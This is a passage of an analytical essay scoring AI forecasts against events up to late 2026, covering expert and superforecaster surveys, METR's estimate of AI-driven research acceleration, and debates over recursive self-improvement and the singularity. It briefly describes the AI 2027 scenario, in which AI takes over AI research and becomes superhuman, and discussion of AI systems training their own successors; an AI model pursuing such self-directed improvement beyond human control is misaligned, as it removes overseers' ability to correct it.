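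Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked at the same list in 2023 and concluded that the experts had got the pace of progress "just right", which was a fair verdict at the time. Of the five milestones in the table due by early 2026, two arrived on time, one early and two late. The late ones involved a robot and a video game that few researchers were still working on.

The mathematics forecasts look much worse by comparison, but the only long-range forecasts we can score so far are those that turned out to be too late. By December 2026, a milestone forecast for 2050 had either arrived early or not arrived yet. The expired dates for human-level AI have the opposite bias. A fairer test is how much chance the researchers gave to an early success. If they thought each year as likely as the next, an even chance by 2050 implies about an 18% chance by the end of 2025, and giving 18% to an event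 that happens is an ordinary mistake.

Researchers made the same mistake in October 2023, when GPT-4 was already on sale. They expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 22 years and to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in 27. These are seven famous questions (one since solved) for which an American institute offered a million dollars each. In November 2026, three years after the survey, a proof made with AI settled another, the Riemann hypothesis.

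The blog Planned Obsolescence disagrees with *Asterisk*, and argues that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. Both may be right. Grace's team compared forecasts for 18 milestones across its surveys, and for 15 of them researchers in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than researchers in 2016 had. Some of the dates had to be later, because nobody in 2022 could predict that a machine would master Angry Birds in 2019. But if researchers had also become more cautious about other tasks, language models could have surprised them in 2022 even if the models arrived roughly when researchers in 2016 had expected.

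### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

Grace's surveys have no comparison group, so they can't show whether AI researchers forecast better than anyone else. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock co-founded, provided one in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about 2100, and tried to persuade one another.

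By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened on four AI questions. Three were about the benchmarks MATH (a set of competition problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects) and QuALITY (a test of understanding long passages). The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Brier scores treat each outcome as an event that happened.

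| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' Brier score | Superforecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 0.58 | 0.82 |

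Both groups did much worse than someone who answered 50% every time and scored 0.25. The experts were less wrong on every question.

The four results favour the experts modestly. The same improvement in language models lay behind all four, so they are better treated as one event, to which the experts gave about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' probabilities as on the superforecasters'.

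Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate, and the small differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the whole group's forecasts was much better than a typical member's, but it still did not beat extending the trend. Mullins had found the same advantage for trends in his review of older technology forecasts, but there it might have come from easier questions. Here the forecasters and the rules were tested on the same questions.

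### A panel that keeps answering

The institute's second project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in the summer of 2025 and has new questions every month. 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Only 63 of the experts were computer scientists and 57 worked in industry. The rest were economists and staff at policy think tanks, so the term "expert" is broader here than in Grace's surveys.

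*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert in that wave gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives that forecast a good Brier score, 0.16. But the proof came little more than a year into the fifteen-year period, and someone who spread the 60% evenly over those years would have given about a 7% chance of a solution so soon.

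The panel's experts expected AI to improve at programming much more slowly than it did. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, another of the institute's reports, describes their forecasts for the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the score forecast for the end of 2030. This doesn't quite prove the forecast wrong, because the problems change over time and later sets may be harder.

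A third example occurred while the survey was still open. The research organisation METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete by how long they take a human expert. On 20 April 2026, when the panel's eighth wave opened, the best AI system could do tasks of 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR announced a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. For the experts' median to be right, progress would have had to almost stop for the rest of 2026.

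The same wave included a question about AGI. The institute defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts gave conditional probabilities of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts an even overall chance around 2057, about seven years after the conditional date of 2050.

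The question is also about when more than half the panel would agree that AGI existed, not when AGI would exist. The institute worded it this way so that no one would have to decide the matter alone. In an earlier wave, it similarly described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would say that each description had turned out closest. The institute first reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as a 23% chance that it would happen. It changed the wording in its report after readers objected that this was a different claim.

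### Eighteen months of surprises

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared a year and a half of forecasts with events in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd (2026) concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. What they promised in six months typically arrived in six to eighteen.

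Todd's own forecasts were among those that failed. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for company hype. At the time, he predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems written by mathematicians. Models reached 94% by September.

Todd's example for superforecasters is revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by his count it was already $100 billion in July. This error is much smaller than the one on FrontierMath, though it would grow if revenue kept rising.

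Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and his conclusion suits his earlier arguments for early dates. But he reports his own failure as prominently as anyone's, and the tournament and the panel support his conclusion. So does an Open Philanthropy analysis of an earlier Metaculus contest with prize money, which found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

One clear exception is a survey, open to anyone, that asked at the start of 2025 for predictions about that year. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on company revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Most participants followed AI closely, and the group's median date for machines that beat people at every cognitive task was 2030.

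### Knowledge or optimism

AI experts came closer than superforecasters, perhaps because they knew something useful, such as how quickly laboratories were increasing the computing power they used. Or they may have expected more of technology in general, and AI happened to be a field where that made their forecasts more accurate.

The tournament's climate questions help to separate these explanations, because there progress was slower than people expected.

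| Question about 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air in a year | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The experts again expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and this time it made them less accurate. We would expect this if specialists tend to be optimistic about technology in their own field. The evidence covers only two questions, and the climate experts were different people from the AI experts, but it is a good reason not to attribute the AI experts' lead entirely to skill.

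In the 2025 survey, by contrast, optimists were no more accurate than other participants. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared those who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups did about equally well, with the people who gave later dates very slightly ahead. Nearly all the participants followed AI closely, which may have mattered more than their views about the 2030s. However, the group as a whole was about right on benchmarks that year, which left little room for optimists to do better.

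Both explanations are probably partly true. Knowing the recent trend on a benchmark is useful, and anyone can look it up. Believing that the trend will continue is more a matter of temperament, and in these years the optimists were right about AI.

By the spring of 2026, superforecasters had caught up, giving slightly earlier dates for AGI than the panel's experts. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037. Over nine months, they had also raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. Good forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but in 2022 that skill helped less than knowing the subject. Part of the reversal may be due to the panel's economists and policy researchers, who are unlikely to be especially good at forecasting software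 benchmarks.

### From eighteen months to several decades

Accuracy on the tournament's 38 short-range questions had practically no correlation with what people believed about the dangers of the rest of the century. The tournament was partly meant to identify whose long-range dates to trust by ranking people on their recent accuracy, and this did not work. The Epoch AI result is similar, in that people who expected human-level AI early forecast as well over one year as those who expected it late.

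One reason is that long-range forecasts depend on more assumptions than short-range ones. A forecaster can predict machines' test scores next year by extending the recent trend. To predict when machines will do everything people can, the forecaster must also judge whether the trend will continue and whether high test scores mean that a machine can do the work. Two forecasters may therefore agree about every benchmark for the next two years and still disagree by decades about what comes after.

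The company leaders' record illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that what they promise in six months takes six to eighteen. They might be up to a year too early however far ahead they are forecasting, in which case something they promise in five years will take five or six. Or things might take up to three times as long as they say, so that the same promise could take fifteen years. Forecasts that all cover a few months fit both rules equally well.

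Forecasters also tend to be overconfident, even at short range. In *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini describes asking readers questions about AI in 2027 and having them give ranges that they were 90% sure of. One question asked what share of human participants the best AI system would have beaten in a programming contest. The ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no answer could fall within more than half of them. Responses to the other questions showed the same overconfidence. AI researchers can be overconfident too, since 41 of the 157 experts in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' analysis gave a probability of 0% or 100% to at least one event in the next few years.

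Even so, anyone who gave human-level AI a very late date because they expected slow progress on mathematics and programming has lost the main reason for that date in the last eighteen months. The same period has done much less to weaken late dates that depend on robots or on how slowly companies reorganise their work.

The next large batch of tournament questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A yes will favour the experts' view by nine to one, but a no will favour the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to one, because both groups thought a no was much more likely.

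## 2023 to 2026: why forecasters moved their dates, and who disagrees

The median date in a survey can change just because different people answered. Tracking the same people's statements over time avoids this problem and also shows what each person stood to gain from an early or late date.

### Four forecasters who trained in physics

Dario Amodei has a doctorate in biophysics from Princeton and runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In August 2023 he said that within two or three years a model might seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation, which was about right. In October 2024 he set a higher standard, "powerful AI", which he defined as a system that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. He wrote that it could come as early as 2026, and in January 2026 he thought it might be only one or two years away.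 The last two forecasts give the earliest plausible date, so a later arrival would not prove them wrong.

Amodei's forecast about programming was easier to check. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores prominent predictions, marks the 90% forecast as missed. In October 2025 Amodei said it had come true for many teams at Anthropic, but he had not limited the original forecast to his own company.

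Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University and a co-founder of Anthropic, looked for power laws in language models, as physicists often do in other systems. A 2020 paper he led found that a model's prediction error falls roughly as the amount of computing raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the computing cuts the error by about 11%. That law is useful for planning the next model, but it doesn't show how low the error must go before a machine matches a person, so Kaplan's dates also rest on judgement. In December 2025 he told the Guardian that AI would be able to do most white-collar work in two to three years, and that at some point between 2027 and 2030 people would have to decide whether to let AI systems train their own successors. Neither forecast was due by December 2026.

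Elon Musk has a bachelor's degree in physics and owns much of the AI company xAI. In July 2020 he expected AI to be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In March 2024 he said it would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. In January 2026 he moved the first date to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest, and the second to 2030 or 2031. Two of his dates have passed without the predicted event, and his forecasts slipped by about a year each year between 2024 and 2026.

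Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at MIT who now works on machine learning, is much harder to score because he usually quotes other people's dates instead of giving his own. In his 2017 book *Life 3.0* he reported that experts' estimates ranged from a few decades to never. He heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI and organised the 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause for six months.

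Amodei, Kaplan and Musk all studied physics and expect AI early, but their forecasts don't show that physicists in general do. All three also lead companies that need investors to believe in fast progress, and Todd found company leaders slightly too optimistic whatever they had studied. Three people are too few to separate the effect of the degree from the effect of the job.

### Four computer scientists

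Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, although he studied psychology and has a doctorate in AI. In late 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still train radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger lists the forecast as "Radiologists obsolete", which overstates what he said. In 2025 Hinton said he had meant only reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

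For most of his career, Geoffrey Hinton thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. In May 2023, when he left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, he changed this to 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". He gave the same range in August 2025, which moved the implied dates from 2028–2043 to 2030–2045 despite two years of rapid progress. He may have been repeating a round figure.

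In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, who has a doctorate in computer science from McGill University, gave the same range of 5 to 20 years for human-level AI, but added that he was 95% confident in it. He had previously expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries. If the remaining 5% is split evenly between earlier and later dates, he gave it only a 2.5% chance of arriving before 2028. An arrival in 2027 would therefore be a serious miss for him, even though he is known for warning that AI is coming soon. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation that is trying to build safer AI, so he has a professional interest in people taking the risk seriously.

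Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has been the most sceptical of the three about language models. In January 2022 he said that a model trained only on text, even "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Chatbots were getting this right within about a year. In 2024 he thought human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, which is much closer to Hinton's range than you would expect from their public arguments. In January 2025 he predicted that within five years nobody sensible would use language models as the central part of an AI system, a forecast that remains open until 2030. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds a different kind of AI and will do better if he is right.

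Rodney Brooks, a Stanford-trained computer scientist who has founded several robot companies, published a long list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018. He promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050, when he would be 95. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, and some say that it will not happen in his lifetime. Unlike ordinary forecasts, which fail if the event is late, these fail only if it is early, so more of them are counted as correct with every year in which nothing dramatic happens.

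Some of those correct predictions were still useful, because in 2018 car companies were promising driverless vehicles within two or three years. Brooks also predicted that the next big thing after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published papers about it. Language models fit this prediction well, since the design they use dates from 2017. But he did not expect driverless taxis to pick people up and drop them off anywhere in even a limited area of a major American city before 2032, and Waymo was offering such rides to anyone in San Francisco by 2024. Brooks stresses that remote staff still help the cars when they get stuck.

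Brooks's scorecards don't include a date for human-level AI. The closest he has come to giving one was in Martin Ford's 2018 book of interviews, where he said there was an even chance of it by 2200. Ray Kurzweil's answer in the same book was 2029. In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks added a forecast that robot hands would still be far worse than human hands in 2036. So far, his forecasts about robots have been more accurate than his forecasts about software.

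### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project is a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who studied philosophy and used to work at OpenAI. It became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superhuman at everything. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year, but the median forecasts were later, a distinction readers often miss. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and compares the story to an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

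For a while, events seemed to justify later dates. In 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* argued that AI would probably need a trend-breaking breakthrough to take over AI research before 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed predicted in AI 2027, a figure they later raised to 75%. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by their group's own estimate, the speed-up AI gave to research was only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted.

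Then the dates moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI system that a leading company would give up all its human software engineers to keep. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes in August. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, made the large change.

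| When Kokotajlo made the forecast | Event | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| About December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

A "superhuman AI researcher" is a system that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the best human team in the world with no AI. By November everyone who wrote the update thought this would probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task by the end of 2027. They want a pause in development, so early dates suit their argument, but they had published later dates when the evidence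 supported them.

### From one laboratory's speed to a date

The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, interviewed employees and looked at internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on an index that combines many tests, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI.

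The figure that Lifland and colleagues needed was the part of the speed-up that came from AI, because only that part feeds on itself. The arithmetic is roughly

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

They put this number into a computer model of AI progress that they had built earlier. The model runs many simulated futures with different assumptions, and they kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times in November 2026. In the middle one of these, the superhuman researcher arrives in February 2027. They also tried simpler methods:

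| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Earlier model, keeping only futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending how much more each point on the index now speeds up research | July to December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
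| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Much of the evidence for this agreement comes from one company, Anthropic, and the 1.9 is uncertain. When METR included models from all developers, progress was only 1.4 times as fast, and the same arithmetic gives an AI contribution of about 1.3. METR suggested Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

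Filtering the simulations treats METR's estimate as a fact. Before the report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Such a surprise is a reason to doubt the model, but also the measurement. Suppose METR had a 50% chance of reporting a figure like this if the speed-up was real, and a 10% chance if it was not. Starting from 4%, the probability that it was real is then

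(0.04 × 0.5) / (0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.1) ≈ 17%

Other evidence also suggests that the true figure is higher. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's staff say AI makes them about 12 times as fast, and that the company told prospective investors it might soon meet its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on that report, also explains why a factor of 12 is compatible with a factor of 2. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If both have contributed equally to past progress and computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If these matter equally, researchers must work 3² = 9 times as fast to triple the output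 with the same computing power. The easy ideas also run out sooner, which raises her rough estimate to 10.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found people's reaction to the news more striking than the news itself. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and said that anyone who had listened to the companies should have changed their dates months earlier. Others moved further, including Paul Christiano, who saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Several of these people were responding to the same METR report, so their new dates should not count as separate evidence.

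### Patel and the lesson of mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had argued for more than a year that AI systems were held back by their inability to learn on the job. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

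He also cited METR, but progress in mathematics had particularly impressed him. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve school competition problems. In 2025 they won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. In the autumn of 2026 a model solved a Millennium Prize Problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.

The philosopher Toby Ord objected that AI was good at proofs but had shown very little ability to ask deep questions or open new fields. Patel accepted this but argued that it supported his side, because the skill AI already has in mathematics would be worth more in AI research. In his view, mathematicians want to understand things, so solved conjectures have limited value to them. An AI company mostly wants a recipe that works, and is willing to find one by trying thousands of combinations of known ideas.

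Patel's readers raised a harder problem, which he discussed in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). A proof is right or wrong, but Cindy Wu argued that much of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measurements that a model cannot cheat. Patel answered that good measurements already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that improvements made for one task tend to help with others. Researchers designed the transformer, the basis of today's language models, for translation, but it also works for images and much else.

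This is a good answer about algorithms but a weaker one about abilities. Patel himself says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize Problems and still can't edit his videos. He expects faster AI research to fix that, but whether it will is the point in dispute. The comparison with mathematics is also incomplete, because a machine can check a proof, while a new training method has to be tried on expensive computers, sometimes for weeks.

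### Erdil's case for 2040

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that cost may stop the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that takes AI past every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

They disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving itself on a roughly fixed stock of computers and data. Erdil accepts that AI will help with research, but he doubts that the improvements will build on one another long enough to produce ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence so far is too weak to support much confidence in a software-only singularity.

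Cotra's assumption that researchers and experiments matter equally shows how this could happen. Suppose a discovery doubles software efficiency, so the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. With no extra computing for experiments, research goes only √2, or 1.41, times as fast. If the next doubling takes 1.3 times as much work as the last, it takes less time and progress accelerates. If it takes 1.6 times as much work, it takes more time and the loop gradually slows. Better software may also reduce the computing that experiments need, which would help keep the loop going. Nobody has measured these quantities well enough to say which case applies.

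The year METR studied doesn't settle the question either, because Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout. It shows that AI can speed up research when laboratories also keep buying chips. Kokotajlo replies that automated researchers would soon remove the weaknesses of current systems, including their need for far more data than a person needs. He may be right, but his argument assumes that the loop is already working well.

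Erdil still expects substantial progress soon. He predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Those two forecasts will be easy to check, unlike his date for full automation. Patel had planned a debate but found that the two men agreed more than he expected.

### Quiggin's knife-edge

The Australian economist John Quiggin asks whether the rest of the economy will pay for it all. In the subtitle of *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) says that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away, but he gives no argument for that number. The essay mostly reprints his review of Kurzweil's 2005 book, which he posted on the blog Crooked Timber as John Q (2005), *Singularity draft review*. Its argument about growth is much better than the subtitle.

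It depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how much more people buy when the price falls. If the elasticity is ε and the price halves, total spending is multiplied by 2^(ε − 1). With ε = 1.5, spending rises by 41%, and computing takes up a growing share of the economy until the whole economy grows as rapidly as computing does. If ε is 0.5, spending falls by 29%, and computing becomes nearly free while the rest of the economy goes on as before. Computing's share stays the same only when ε is very close to 1, which is why Quiggin calls steady growth a knife-edge.

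In 2005 he thought the elasticity was slightly above 1. His example of a transformed industry was communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5% a year to 70% once messages became digital. But he noted that Americans were spending longer in their cars than a generation earlier, and that for some problems, such as weather forecasting, even computers many times faster bring only small improvements. He was not persuaded that the singularity was near, but he would not rule out very rapid growth.

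Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, applied the same reasoning to the AI boom at the end of November. AI might transform a few activities, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others largely unchanged. Society would still benefit, but investors would lose most of the money they had put into data centres, and construction would stop. He found this slightly more plausible than AI taking over the economy, but said no one could be sure.

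Quiggin's objection is strongest when combined with Erdil's. If software can improve itself on existing computers, a laboratory needs little from the outside economy, so low demand would not stop it. But if the laboratory needs ever more chips, somebody has to pay for them, and customers will do so only if AI becomes useful well beyond coding and mathematics. If Quiggin is right, a machine that outperforms every scientist could still arrive, but it might come later and change ordinary life less than Patel or Kokotajlo expects.

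### Altman's singularity

Sam Altman, who left a computer science degree at Stanford after two years and now runs OpenAI, has been inconsistent about whether the singularity has begun. In June 2025 he wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. In July 2026 he told a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In December he said on another podcast that people were "on the eve of the singularity", as *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports. The December statement puts the singularity in the future, so he had changed either his mind or his definition since July.

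In July, ABC News took him to mean that AI could now improve itself. This was true in a weak sense, because AI was doing some of the work of building better AI. Patel reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. But engineers have used computers to design faster computers for decades, and few people called that a singularity. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion also requires each round of improvement to make the next one come faster or go further. METR found that progress at one company had sped up over a year, which is consistent with either the start of an explosion or a single step up to a new steady pace.

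By December Altman seemed to be using this stricter meaning. He described "full RSI", or recursive self-improvement, as something people had not yet switched on, and said he was not very confident that it would go well. He wanted limits on how fast and how far it could go. He heads a company that sells AI, so he gains from excitement about it, but calling for limits doesn't obviously serve that interest.

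He also said that he could make no confident prediction about 2029. Despite the resemblance, this isn't good evidence of Vernor Vinge's barrier to foresight, because Herbert Simon could not predict 1967 either, and superhuman machines weren't the cause.

The replies in July and August divided along similar lines. *Sam Altman "Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz" dedi* (Küstür, 2026), a Turkish technology report, noted that Altman's singularity was nothing like the sudden, uncontrolled break of science fiction. *Sam Altman says AI has entered 'singularity' era* (Mullick, 2026) described experts as divided over whether AI had reached the threshold. Two South African specialists interviewed for *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) agreed on the test but reached opposite conclusions. In September, the technologist Ramez Naam argued in a guest post that no intelligence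 explosion was imminent. The economics blogger Noah Smith cites that post in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) and doubts that safety debates should focus on such an event.

Mowshowitz offers a more useful test than any of the slogans. He writes that self-improvement has no single starting moment, but that it has clearly begun once humans are less and less involved, progress keeps accelerating, and the progress still to come would have taken many years at the old pace. In August 2026, people still led nearly three-quarters of Anthropic's AI research work.
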